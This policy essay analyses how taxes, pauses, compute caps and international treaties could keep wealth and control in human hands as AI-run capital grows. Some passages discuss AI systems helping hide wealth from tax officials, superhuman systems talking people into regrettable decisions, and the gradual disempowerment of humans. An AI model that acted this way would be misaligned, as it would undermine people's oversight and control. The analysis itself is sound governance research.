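According to Trammell and Patel, about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing the living does. Trammell and Patel suggest combining high taxes on large inheritances with subsidies for small ones, perhaps on top of a payment to every newborn. This could spread human wealth more evenly, but it would raise nothing from a fund that an AI system runs forever.

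Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But if an acre earns at most $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it at a tax of $1,100. Trammell and Patel point out that taxes on natural resources therefore cannot exceed those resources' share of income, currently less than 5%. If wealth earns 20% a year, such taxes could raise at most 1% of wealth annually. Even if AI systems owned land in proportion to their other wealth, governments took all the rent, and people saved it, the floor with a 5% gap would be only about 20%.

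The limit would loosen if land and energy became the main bottlenecks. Korinek and Lockwood also consider radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots, rare earth deposits and unique datasets worth taxing. Some of these are less fixed in supply than they look, since companies can search for new deposits. Energy is practical to tax because, as Growiec and colleagues note, governments can measure electricity use with existing meters.

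### Rents and normal returns

Korinek and Lockwood define a normal return as what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, given its risk, and a rent as any return above that. Suppose a company would build a data centre for a return of 10% but expects 30%. The government could tax away almost all of the extra 20 percentage points, and the company would still build it.

Unlike taxing rents, taxing the normal return would make some investments no longer worth making. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing rents heavily in both stages. Rents could be large if a few companies dominate AI, and one option is a windfall tax that starts once profits pass a set level.

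How a tax would affect the human share depends on why AI wealth grows faster. If AI systems earn 25% because they hold a monopoly, while humans earn a normal 20%, a full tax on rents would close the 5-point gap without discouraging investment. If both earn 20% and the growth gap exists because humans spend more, there is no rent to tax, and only a tax on normal returns could narrow the gap.

In practice, governments struggle to tell the two apart. If ten similar projects lost everything, a company that earned 300% on a successful model may have been lucky rather than overpaid. Taxing away the winner's gains without accounting for the others' losses would discourage further attempts. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that what looks like a fixed resource in the short run may be capital that companies would have built more of without the tax.

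### The case against high capital taxes

The strongest objection is that high capital taxes could make even the people who receive the transfers poorer. In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, the government can replace any policy that taxes the normal return to capital with one that doesn't, making some people better off and no one worse off. The new policy raises the same revenue by taxing consumption, so it can pay for the same transfers without discouraging investment.

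Trammell and Patel, who support taxing capital, concede that the loss from such a tax could be much larger in an AI economy than it is today. At present, when people save less, the economy ends up smaller, but its long-run growth rate depends mainly on technology. When machines can build more machines without human workers, saving less permanently slows growth, so the loss compounds.

If AI capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, the higher of Korinek and Lockwood's two tax rates, 11%, at first funds payments to people 2.6 times as large as the lower rate, 4%, does. But the lower rate leaves more capital to grow, so its payments are larger after about 14 years and some 13 times as large after 50. A voter who cares about their grandchildren might well choose the lower rate, even with no sympathy for the owners of AI.

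This is a strong argument about consumption, but it applies much less to who controls the capital, which is what the human share measures. The consumption tax that makes everyone better off in the first stage would still let ownership become completely concentrated. Korinek and Lockwood also drop the objection in their second stage, where taxing consumption no longer reaches most of the gains.

How much the tax slows growth also depends on how the taxpayer and the recipients behave. The AI entity in their model spends the same fraction of its resources at any tax rate, so the tax doesn't discourage it from investing. If people reinvest what they receive, the money still adds to the capital stock, under different owners. Growth slows most if AI companies respond by investing less, or if people consume the proceeds. A tax large enough to keep the human share high would therefore slow growth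 much less if the proceeds went into a public fund that reinvests them than if they paid for a basic income that people spend.

Today, high taxes can discourage people from working hard or starting companies. Trammell and Patel mention that once machines do both, redistribution becomes easier in one respect, because governments no longer need to leave people large rewards to do them.

### Moving capital out of reach

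If only one country taxes AI capital, it may lose that capital to others. Capital is already easier to move than workers, which Trammell and Patel think is probably the main reason governments tax it less. Existing factories rarely move, but their owners can build new ones in other countries.

Capital moves to low-tax countries faster when returns are high. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to end up with twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes no more than a year. The shift is also faster when equipment quickly becomes obsolete, because the investor leaves less old capital behind.

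Automation also makes it easier for companies to move. Factories today need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could operate in almost any empty region, at least until land or energy runs short. Trammell and Patel add that new technology may let companies use international waters and outer space, where no country can easily tax them.

Even a small amount of untaxed AI wealth would eventually undo the floor under the human share. Suppose 99% of AI-controlled wealth is taxed at 2% a year and 1% is untaxed. Even if no wealth moves between the two parts, the untaxed part grows 2 percentage points faster and overtakes the taxed part after about 230 years. With a 20% tax, this takes only about 23 years. From then on, most AI wealth is untaxed, and the human share falls towards zero as if there were no tax. A higher rate raises the floor only if the tax covers nearly everyone, and it also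 increases the reward for avoiding the tax.

Countries could agree on a common tax to prevent this, and they share a strong interest in doing so. Today, they can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves, because its real economy is usually small. But Trammell and Patel warn that in a fully automated economy, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and threaten any country that tried to punish it. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before a haven had attracted much AI capital. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI could help by detecting cheating sooner and making threats of punishment more credible.

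### The global minimum tax

The closest thing to such an agreement is the minimum tax developed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), known as Pillar Two. Under the rules described in Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub*, multinational groups with a yearly turnover of at least €750 million must pay at least 15% on their profits. If a country charges a company only 8%, it can collect the other 7 points as a top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect them instead, so a low-tax country gains little by refusing.

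About 65 jurisdictions had adopted the minimum corporate tax or were introducing it by mid-2026, according to an OECD report cited in Globes' *האוצר מנסה לקדם מס חברות מינימלי. מה זה אומר?* The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland, long known for its low corporate tax, expects the top-up to raise about €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. In Israel, the law took effect in January 2026, but a parliamentary dispute over charities delayed the rules needed to apply it.

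The system has also become more flexible. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* describes two packages. The "Side-by-Side" package from January 2026 added permanent safe harbours, and a September package prepared for countries to review each other's laws. The January package followed a 2025 G7 understanding to exempt groups with American parent companies from top-up taxes that other countries collect on their foreign profits. Many leading AI companies are American, so this exemption covers much of the capital that a tax on AI would need to reach. Local top-up taxes, such as Ireland's, can still apply to these companies' subsidiaries.

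Competition to cut corporate taxes has at least paused. The OECD put the average combined corporate tax rate across many major economies at 21.2% in 2025, roughly flat for a third year (Pinner 2026, *OECD Says Corporate Tax Rates Stayed Flat At 21.2% In 2025*).

Rates of this size would have a substantial effect if they applied to everything AI systems earned. With a return of 20%, a 15% tax takes 3% of AI wealth a year, enough to keep the human share of wealth from falling below 60% if AI wealth would otherwise grow 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. But that calculation assumes that companies can't deduct what they reinvest and that people save all the proceeds. Corporate taxes today allow deductions for reinvestment, and governments spend most of the revenue. The minimum tax is therefore evidence that countries can coordinate on a rate, but weaker evidence that existing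 taxes would protect the human share.

### How people respond to wealth taxes

A few European countries have taxed wealth for long enough to show how owners react. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compares Swiss cantons, which set their own rates. When a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43% within six years. In detailed records from two cantons, people moving accounted for about 24% of this effect and higher house prices for 21%. Extra saving could explain only a small part of the rest, so much of it was probably wealth people had previously concealed. Swiss authorities relied on taxpayers to declare their own financial assets.

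If raising a tax rate has the opposite effect of cutting it, an increase from 1% to 2% would shrink the reported tax base by about 30%, so revenue would rise by about 40% instead of doubling.

Denmark cut its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% in 1989 and abolished the tax in 1997. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2020) compared households that the reforms affected differently and found that lower taxes increased wealth, with a larger effect for the very wealthy than for the moderately wealthy.

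Norwegian households did the opposite and saved more when they owed more wealth tax, mainly by earning more from work. Marius Ring's *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* found this by comparing neighbours who owed different amounts because the official valuations of otherwise similar homes jumped at boundaries between them. The households seem to have had a target for their future wealth and made up for what the tax took.

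Together, the studies suggest that enforcement matters at least as much as the effect on saving. The Swiss response would probably have been smaller if banks had reported their customers' assets directly. But all three countries taxed human households at low rates, in economies where capital earned ordinary returns. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how an AI-run company would respond to a tax of 10% or 20% a year, especially if it could move its next data centre within months.

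### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to an Associated Press count in Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Most of the money would have gone to healthcare. Very wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to the campaign against the tax, while its supporters raised $33.5 million.

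The opponents had a lot to lose. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* puts the fortune of Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the largest donor, at about $260 billion. Five per cent of that is $13 billion, more than a hundred times the $102 million he gave. Brin had moved to Nevada before the date that determined who would owe the tax. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, had much of his wealth in Stripe shares that he could not easily sell for cash. A tax payable in shares would have avoided this problem.

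Proponents of California's proposed 5% tax on billionaires' wealth expected it to raise $100 billion. CBS News cites a Stanford University study that projected about $30 billion and estimated that departing billionaires had already taken $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. Departures alone cannot explain the lower figure, because a 5% tax on the remaining wealth would still raise about $63 billion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the proposal and argued that California had attracted more venture funding since the tax was proposed.

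Despite this result, other taxes on the rich won support. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high incomes, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Californians also extended an existing tax increase on high incomes. But personal income taxes are a poor substitute if AI-controlled companies keep their profits and their owners never sell, because the gains never become personal income.

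Even if it had passed, a one-time tax would only have delayed the decline in the human share of wealth. With a growth gap of 5%, taking 5% of AI-controlled wealth once delays the decline by about one year when humans hold nearly everything, and by two years when they hold half. Taxing at the same rate every year would prevent the decline entirely if people saved the proceeds. A yearly tax is now harder to introduce in California, where voters narrowly approved Proposition 42. It bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, and state lawmakers cannot override it without another public vote.

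## Agreements to slow or cap AI growth

Companies and governments could limit AI growth directly, for example by pausing the training of new models, restricting chips or reserving some decisions for humans. A yearly tax, by contrast, lets AI systems outgrow people and then passes part of the gains to people. Most limits proposed or tried in 2026 are temporary, and a temporary limit affects the human share of wealth very differently from a permanent one.

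### What a pause buys

A pause that keeps the growth gap at zero delays every later milestone by exactly its own length and leaves the end point unchanged. For a slowdown that only narrows the gap,

delay = length of slowdown × (1 − reduced gap / original gap)

so cutting a 5% gap to 2% for ten years delays all later milestones by six years. (This formula and the examples below that carry no source are illustrative arithmetic.)

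Freezing AI-controlled wealth would gain a little more time, because human wealth would keep growing. If human wealth grows by 3% a year, a ten-year freeze delays the decline by 16 years when the usual gap in growth rates is 5 percentage points, but by only 10.6 years when the gap is 50 points.

Most real pauses stop only one activity, so they can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a pause, with other research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too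 low.

A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research would slow progress more. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions.

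Faster AI growth after a pause can also cancel the pause's effect. If companies keep buying chips during a five-year pause, and the growth gap is then twice as wide for five years, the human share ends up where it would have been without the pause.

A pause changes the long-run outcome only if people use the time for something that lasts. They could learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, set up a public fund that owns part of every AI company, or agree on a yearly tax. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, and this move may achieve more than the six-week pause.

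### What a permanent cap would have to limit

If an agreement prevents AI-controlled wealth from ever growing faster than human wealth, the human share never falls below its level when the cap begins. With a 5% gap in annual growth rates until then, that level is 89% if the cap begins after 50 years and 40% if it begins after 100.

The cap doesn't need to match human growth exactly. If it let AI wealth grow half a percentage point a year faster than human wealth, the human share would take over 900 years to fall from 99% to half. But a cap at a fixed rate could fail if human growth slows. If the cap allowed AI wealth to grow by 3% a year and human wealth stagnated, the same fall would take only about 150 years.

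No government measures AI-controlled wealth, so most proposals limit something that inspectors can count or observe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, contains a draft moratorium that limits computing power. A fixed cap becomes weaker every year because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If efficiency keeps improving about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli's sources suggest, a training run at the cap after five years will match one that would have needed almost 100 times as much compute at the start. To remain as strict, the cap would have to fall over time, or the agreement would have to restrict research as well.

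Under a licensing system, companies need a regulator's approval. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would not require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

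Limits on deployment affect the human share most directly, because AI systems don't control anything they aren't allowed to make decisions about. A law could require that humans choose a pension fund's investments or run a country's power grid. But a reserved sector preserves the human share only if it grows as fast as the rest of the economy. If a law in 1800 had reserved all American farms for one group of people, that group would have controlled much of the economy then but only about 1% of it today.

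The United States and China may have agreed on one such limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the American Treasury secretary, who said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

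### When one region keeps growing

Suppose every country except one accepts a cap. The holdout starts with a fraction q of the world's resources and grows d faster each year than the rest. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at q/(1−q) and grows by a factor of e^d a year, so the holdout equals the rest of the world after

t = ln((1−q)/q) / d

With 5% of the world's resources and a growth advantage of 20 percentage points, this takes about 15 years.

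| Holdout's share at the start | Years to equal the rest, if it grows 5 points a year faster | 20 points faster | 100 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 59 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 92 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 138 | 35 | 6.9 |

Recruiting more members to an agreement adds relatively little to the time a holdout needs to catch up. A holdout with 0.1% of the world's resources needs only a little more than twice as long as one with 5%, despite being fifty times smaller. Halving the holdout's growth advantage always doubles the time. Members would therefore gain more by slowing the holdout, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or buy its products, than by persuading one more small country to join, unless that country makes chips or is especially important for some other reason.

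If AI systems control most of the holdout's resources, the worldwide human share falls towards zero even though every member respects the cap. AI wealth that escapes a tax has the same effect.

The formula treats the holdout's speed as given, but that speed may depend on the progress of the countries that slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. The companies can train on the answers of American models, buy older training data cheaply and copy techniques that others have already tested. Chinese models now trail American ones by six to seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months without this help.

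The estimate relies on work by IFP, a think tank, that starts from a roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose only a little over three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before public release might even widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

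IFP had little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from copying, and the benefit may already be shrinking. Anthropic says it has early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data copiers can harvest by 90–99%, although it expects copiers to find ways around them. If China already advances mainly on its own, an American pause would slow it down less.

Lifland thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China, because he believes making superintelligent AI very safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. This disagreement is mostly about how long the slowdown has to last. Both views could be right, since a country with a 13-month lead may be able to slow down alone for a few months but not for a decade. A permanent cap would outlast any lead, so it requires an agreement under either view.

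### What inspectors would have to find

A secret project inside a member country is also a holdout, and nobody can penalise it until they find it. A hidden project with 5% of the world's resources and a growth advantage of 20 percentage points would need about 15 years to match everyone else. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each year, it has about a one-in-five chance of staying hidden that long. At 30% a year, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But with a growth advantage of 100 points, the project needs only about three years, and even at a 30% yearly chance of detection it has about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden until it catches up. Inspections that are adequate at today's growth rates could therefore be too slow during an AI boom.

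Penalties also have limited power to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is one in four, a fine deters only those who would gain less than a quarter of the fine by cheating. Someone who expects to dominate the world economy has more to gain than any fine could take away, and could refuse to pay after succeeding. Members would therefore have to stop a large project early instead of relying on punishment later.

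In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the draft because the members do not trust each other.

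The draft also prohibits research that would make the agreement harder to verify. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the chips, a project could become small enough for inspectors to miss. Chips are comparatively easy to monitor, since few factories can make the most advanced ones and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Research is harder to monitor because a researcher can develop a new idea without a chip factory or a large data centre. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledges that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI work.

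Under the proposal, people would forgo whatever good the prohibited systems might have done, and governments would have to outlaw part of a scientific field and search for people who continue to work in it. Whether this is worth it depends largely on a premise in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Amodei rejects this premise because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

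### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state has ratified it, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls.

Several things made phasing out CFCs easier. A small number of companies produced most CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to convert their factories and gave them about ten more years. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

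The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has worked only partly. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today about nine do, and South Africa gave up its weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

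A country that feels threatened has no good substitute for a nuclear weapon, whereas a refrigerator company has a cheap one for CFCs. Once the country has the weapon, it is also much harder for others to punish. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons while the other members agree not to have any, which many of them resent.

Most drafts of an AI treaty borrow from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* draws on the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also relies on historical precedents. As with CFCs, AI has the advantage that only a few companies can make the key product. Otherwise it looks more like nuclear weapons, because a country could gain enormously by cheating and, if it succeeded, might be impossible to punish.

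AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because AI-run factories can pay for more factories, while a nuclear arsenal doesn't grow on its own. The world has lived with a small nuclear holdout for two decades, but a small AI holdout may not stay small. Exempting the leading countries, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, might persuade them to sign, but it would defeat the purpose because their AI systems would continue to outgrow people.

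### What companies tried in 2026

Without an agreement, a company that pauses alone risks losing ground to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a June post on the Tech Trenches blog, argued that the company would never have to keep that promise because at least one rival would always refuse.

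In July, employees of leading AI companies made a similar point about competition in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory added that controlling the pace works only if it is done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

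The signatories may also have wanted a fairly modest slowdown. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. If so, the growth gap could widen even during the slowdown.

Companies did pause some work over the following months, mostly for safety and security reasons. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*,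 OpenAI wrote that such decisions put it at a real competitive disadvantage and complained that it makes them without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

In September, Amodei called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has granted full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

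Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

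Outsiders cannot check either the 14-day wait or the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the schedule really did change. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would need to know much more.

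Other companies kept releasing AI products that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Anthropic also released products, but it has now put new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### What governments tried

In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no caps, but Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which could make a later limit easier to verify.

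The same week, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel may prevent an accident from becoming a war, but it does not slow AI development in either country. Bessent said in November that even the agreement on military decisions would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI.

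American export controls are closer to a penalty on a holdout, though they don't enforce an agreement. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. This lowers d in the holdout formula. But unilateral controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China could see them as an attempt to hold it back permanently.

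British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists human control and independent verification among his principles. Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose experts believe, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

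The largest obstacle to an agreement is probably the United States. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His government also has little capacity to inspect anyone. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American counterpart to Britain's institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

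### Preventing accidents and keeping control

Nearly all of these measures are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. Amodei's waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. MIRI's proposed halt is much stricter, but it too would end once AI development could continue without catastrophic risk. Growth resumes once the danger has passed, so even a very long halt of this kind only pauses growth in the share model.

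Limits meant to preserve human control would have to stay in place even if AI systems worked as intended. In its November statement, OpenAI argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, so it proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed a similar concern that month when he warned against a "handover" of society to AI.

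OpenAI's limit might do little to protect the human share of wealth. It would cap how intelligent each system may be, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but not how many copies run or how much they own. A billion copies of an AI no cleverer than a good fund manager could still reinvest everything and increase their wealth faster than their human clients. OpenAI also expects to relax the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

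A cap on resources would have the opposite weakness. It could keep 90% of all wealth in human hands while a few extremely intelligent systems talked people into decisions they would later regret. Preserving both human wealth and human judgement would require both kinds of limit.

### The case against slowing

Slowing AI could make people much poorer than they would otherwise be. If human wealth grew by 8% a year alongside unrestricted AI but by only 3% under a cap, people would be almost eleven times as rich after 50 years without the cap. If unrestricted AI wealth grew 5 percentage points faster than human wealth, people would then hold 89% of all wealth, compared with 99% of a much smaller total under the cap. Many people would reasonably accept the smaller share in exchange for being richer.

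Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei moved from biology to AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills a million people a year, each year of delay means up to a million more deaths. A cap would benefit the human share much later, because the share falls slowly at first.

This is a good reason not to impose a permanent cap decades before it is needed. It is weaker if the growth gap is large, because a gap of 50% a year would leave governments only about nine years to negotiate a treaty before the human share fell from 99% to half. Waiting also works only if people can still impose a cap after companies and governments have come to depend on AI.

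Another objection is that careful developers would lose to careless ones. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If only the careful companies slow down, the others will build a larger share of future AI. This counts against a unilateral slowdown that lasts longer than the leader's lead, but much less against a shorter one or an agreement that both sides can verify.

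Some of Amodei's critics worry most about who would enforce a cap. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. In that case, a cap might preserve the total human share but concentrate it among a few officials and shareholders.

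The enforcer may also need powerful AI to catch increasingly sophisticated cheating. If those systems are exempt from the cap, the enforcer becomes a holdout that nobody else has the power to inspect. If it started with 1% of the world's resources and its annual growth rate was 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, it would equal everyone else combined in 23 years. The enforcer would need a cap too, and its members would need some way to impose it, such as keeping control of its chip supply divided among several countries.

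## Whether these limits last as human power declines

Someone has to enforce every tax, ownership rule and cap. Officials must find the wealth, courts must settle disputes, and police or soldiers must act when a company ignores a ruling. People can do this fairly easily while they hold most of the world's wealth. If their power to enforce the rules shrinks along with their share of wealth, a tax that looks adequate today may not keep that share above zero.

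### A tax rate that depends on the human share

A fixed tax τ on AI-controlled wealth, smaller than the growth gap Δ, keeps the human share of wealth, h, from falling below τ/Δ if people save the proceeds. But the rate may itself depend on h. Suppose each side influences policy in proportion to its wealth. Humans want a tax of κ, the AI side wants none, and the compromise is

τ = κ × h

The human share then follows

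yearly change in h = (κ − Δ) × h × (1 − h)

In this equation, the tax in effect subtracts κ from the growth gap Δ, so the human share has no stable floor between zero and one. Humans end up with almost everything if κ is larger than Δ and lose almost everything if it is smaller. If the gap is 5% and κ is 4%, a gap of 1% remains, so the human share falls from 99% to half in about 460 years and keeps falling. A fixed 4% tax would stop the fall at 80%.

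Human power could also matter twice. Suppose lawmakers pass a rate of κ × h, but officials collect only a fraction h of what companies owe, because AI systems help to hide the rest. The effective rate is then

τ = κ × h²

and the human share follows

yearly change in h = (κ × h − Δ) × h × (1 − h)

Now there is a tipping point at h = Δ/κ, which is 50% when Δ = 5% and κ = 10%. Under the same law and growth gap, humans' share of all wealth rises to 90% in about a century if it starts at 55%, but falls to 10% over that time if it starts at 45%.

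| Tax rate on AI-controlled wealth | Politics it stands for | Human share in the long run, with a 5% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, fixed | The rule holds whoever is powerful | 80% |
| 4% × √h | Human influence falls more slowly than human wealth | 64% |
| 4% × h | Wealth buys influence in proportion | 0 |
| 10% × h² | Humans need influence both to pass the tax and to collect it | 100% from above 50%, otherwise 0 |

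The second row might describe a country where money matters in politics but everyone has an equal vote. If the human share of wealth falls to a quarter, the tax rate only halves, and that is enough to create a floor.

A wider growth gap can also raise a tipping point. If the gap grows from 5% to 8%, the tipping point in the last row rises from 50% to 80%, and a society in which humans hold 70% of all wealth goes from recovery to decline even if its politics don't change.

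Caps have a similar weakness. Suppose enforcement can reduce the growth gap Δ by κ × h, where h is the human share, but cannot push the gap below zero. The human share then stays constant if it starts above Δ/κ and falls towards zero if it starts below that level.

These equations are illustrative. Nobody has measured how tax rates respond to h, and political power may depend more on votes or weapons than on wealth. But the equations do show that a floor requires enforcement to weaken more slowly than the human share.

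### Why states look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Kulveit and five co-authors, gives reasons to expect enforcement to weaken quickly. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintentional influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

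A government, for example, needs its citizens' taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. A government also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order. Even a dictator depends on them and has to worry about an uprising.

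AI could remove each of these reasons, even if elections continued. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' schools. Automated forces would not refuse orders out of sympathy for protesters, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might no longer understand the rules well enough to object to them.

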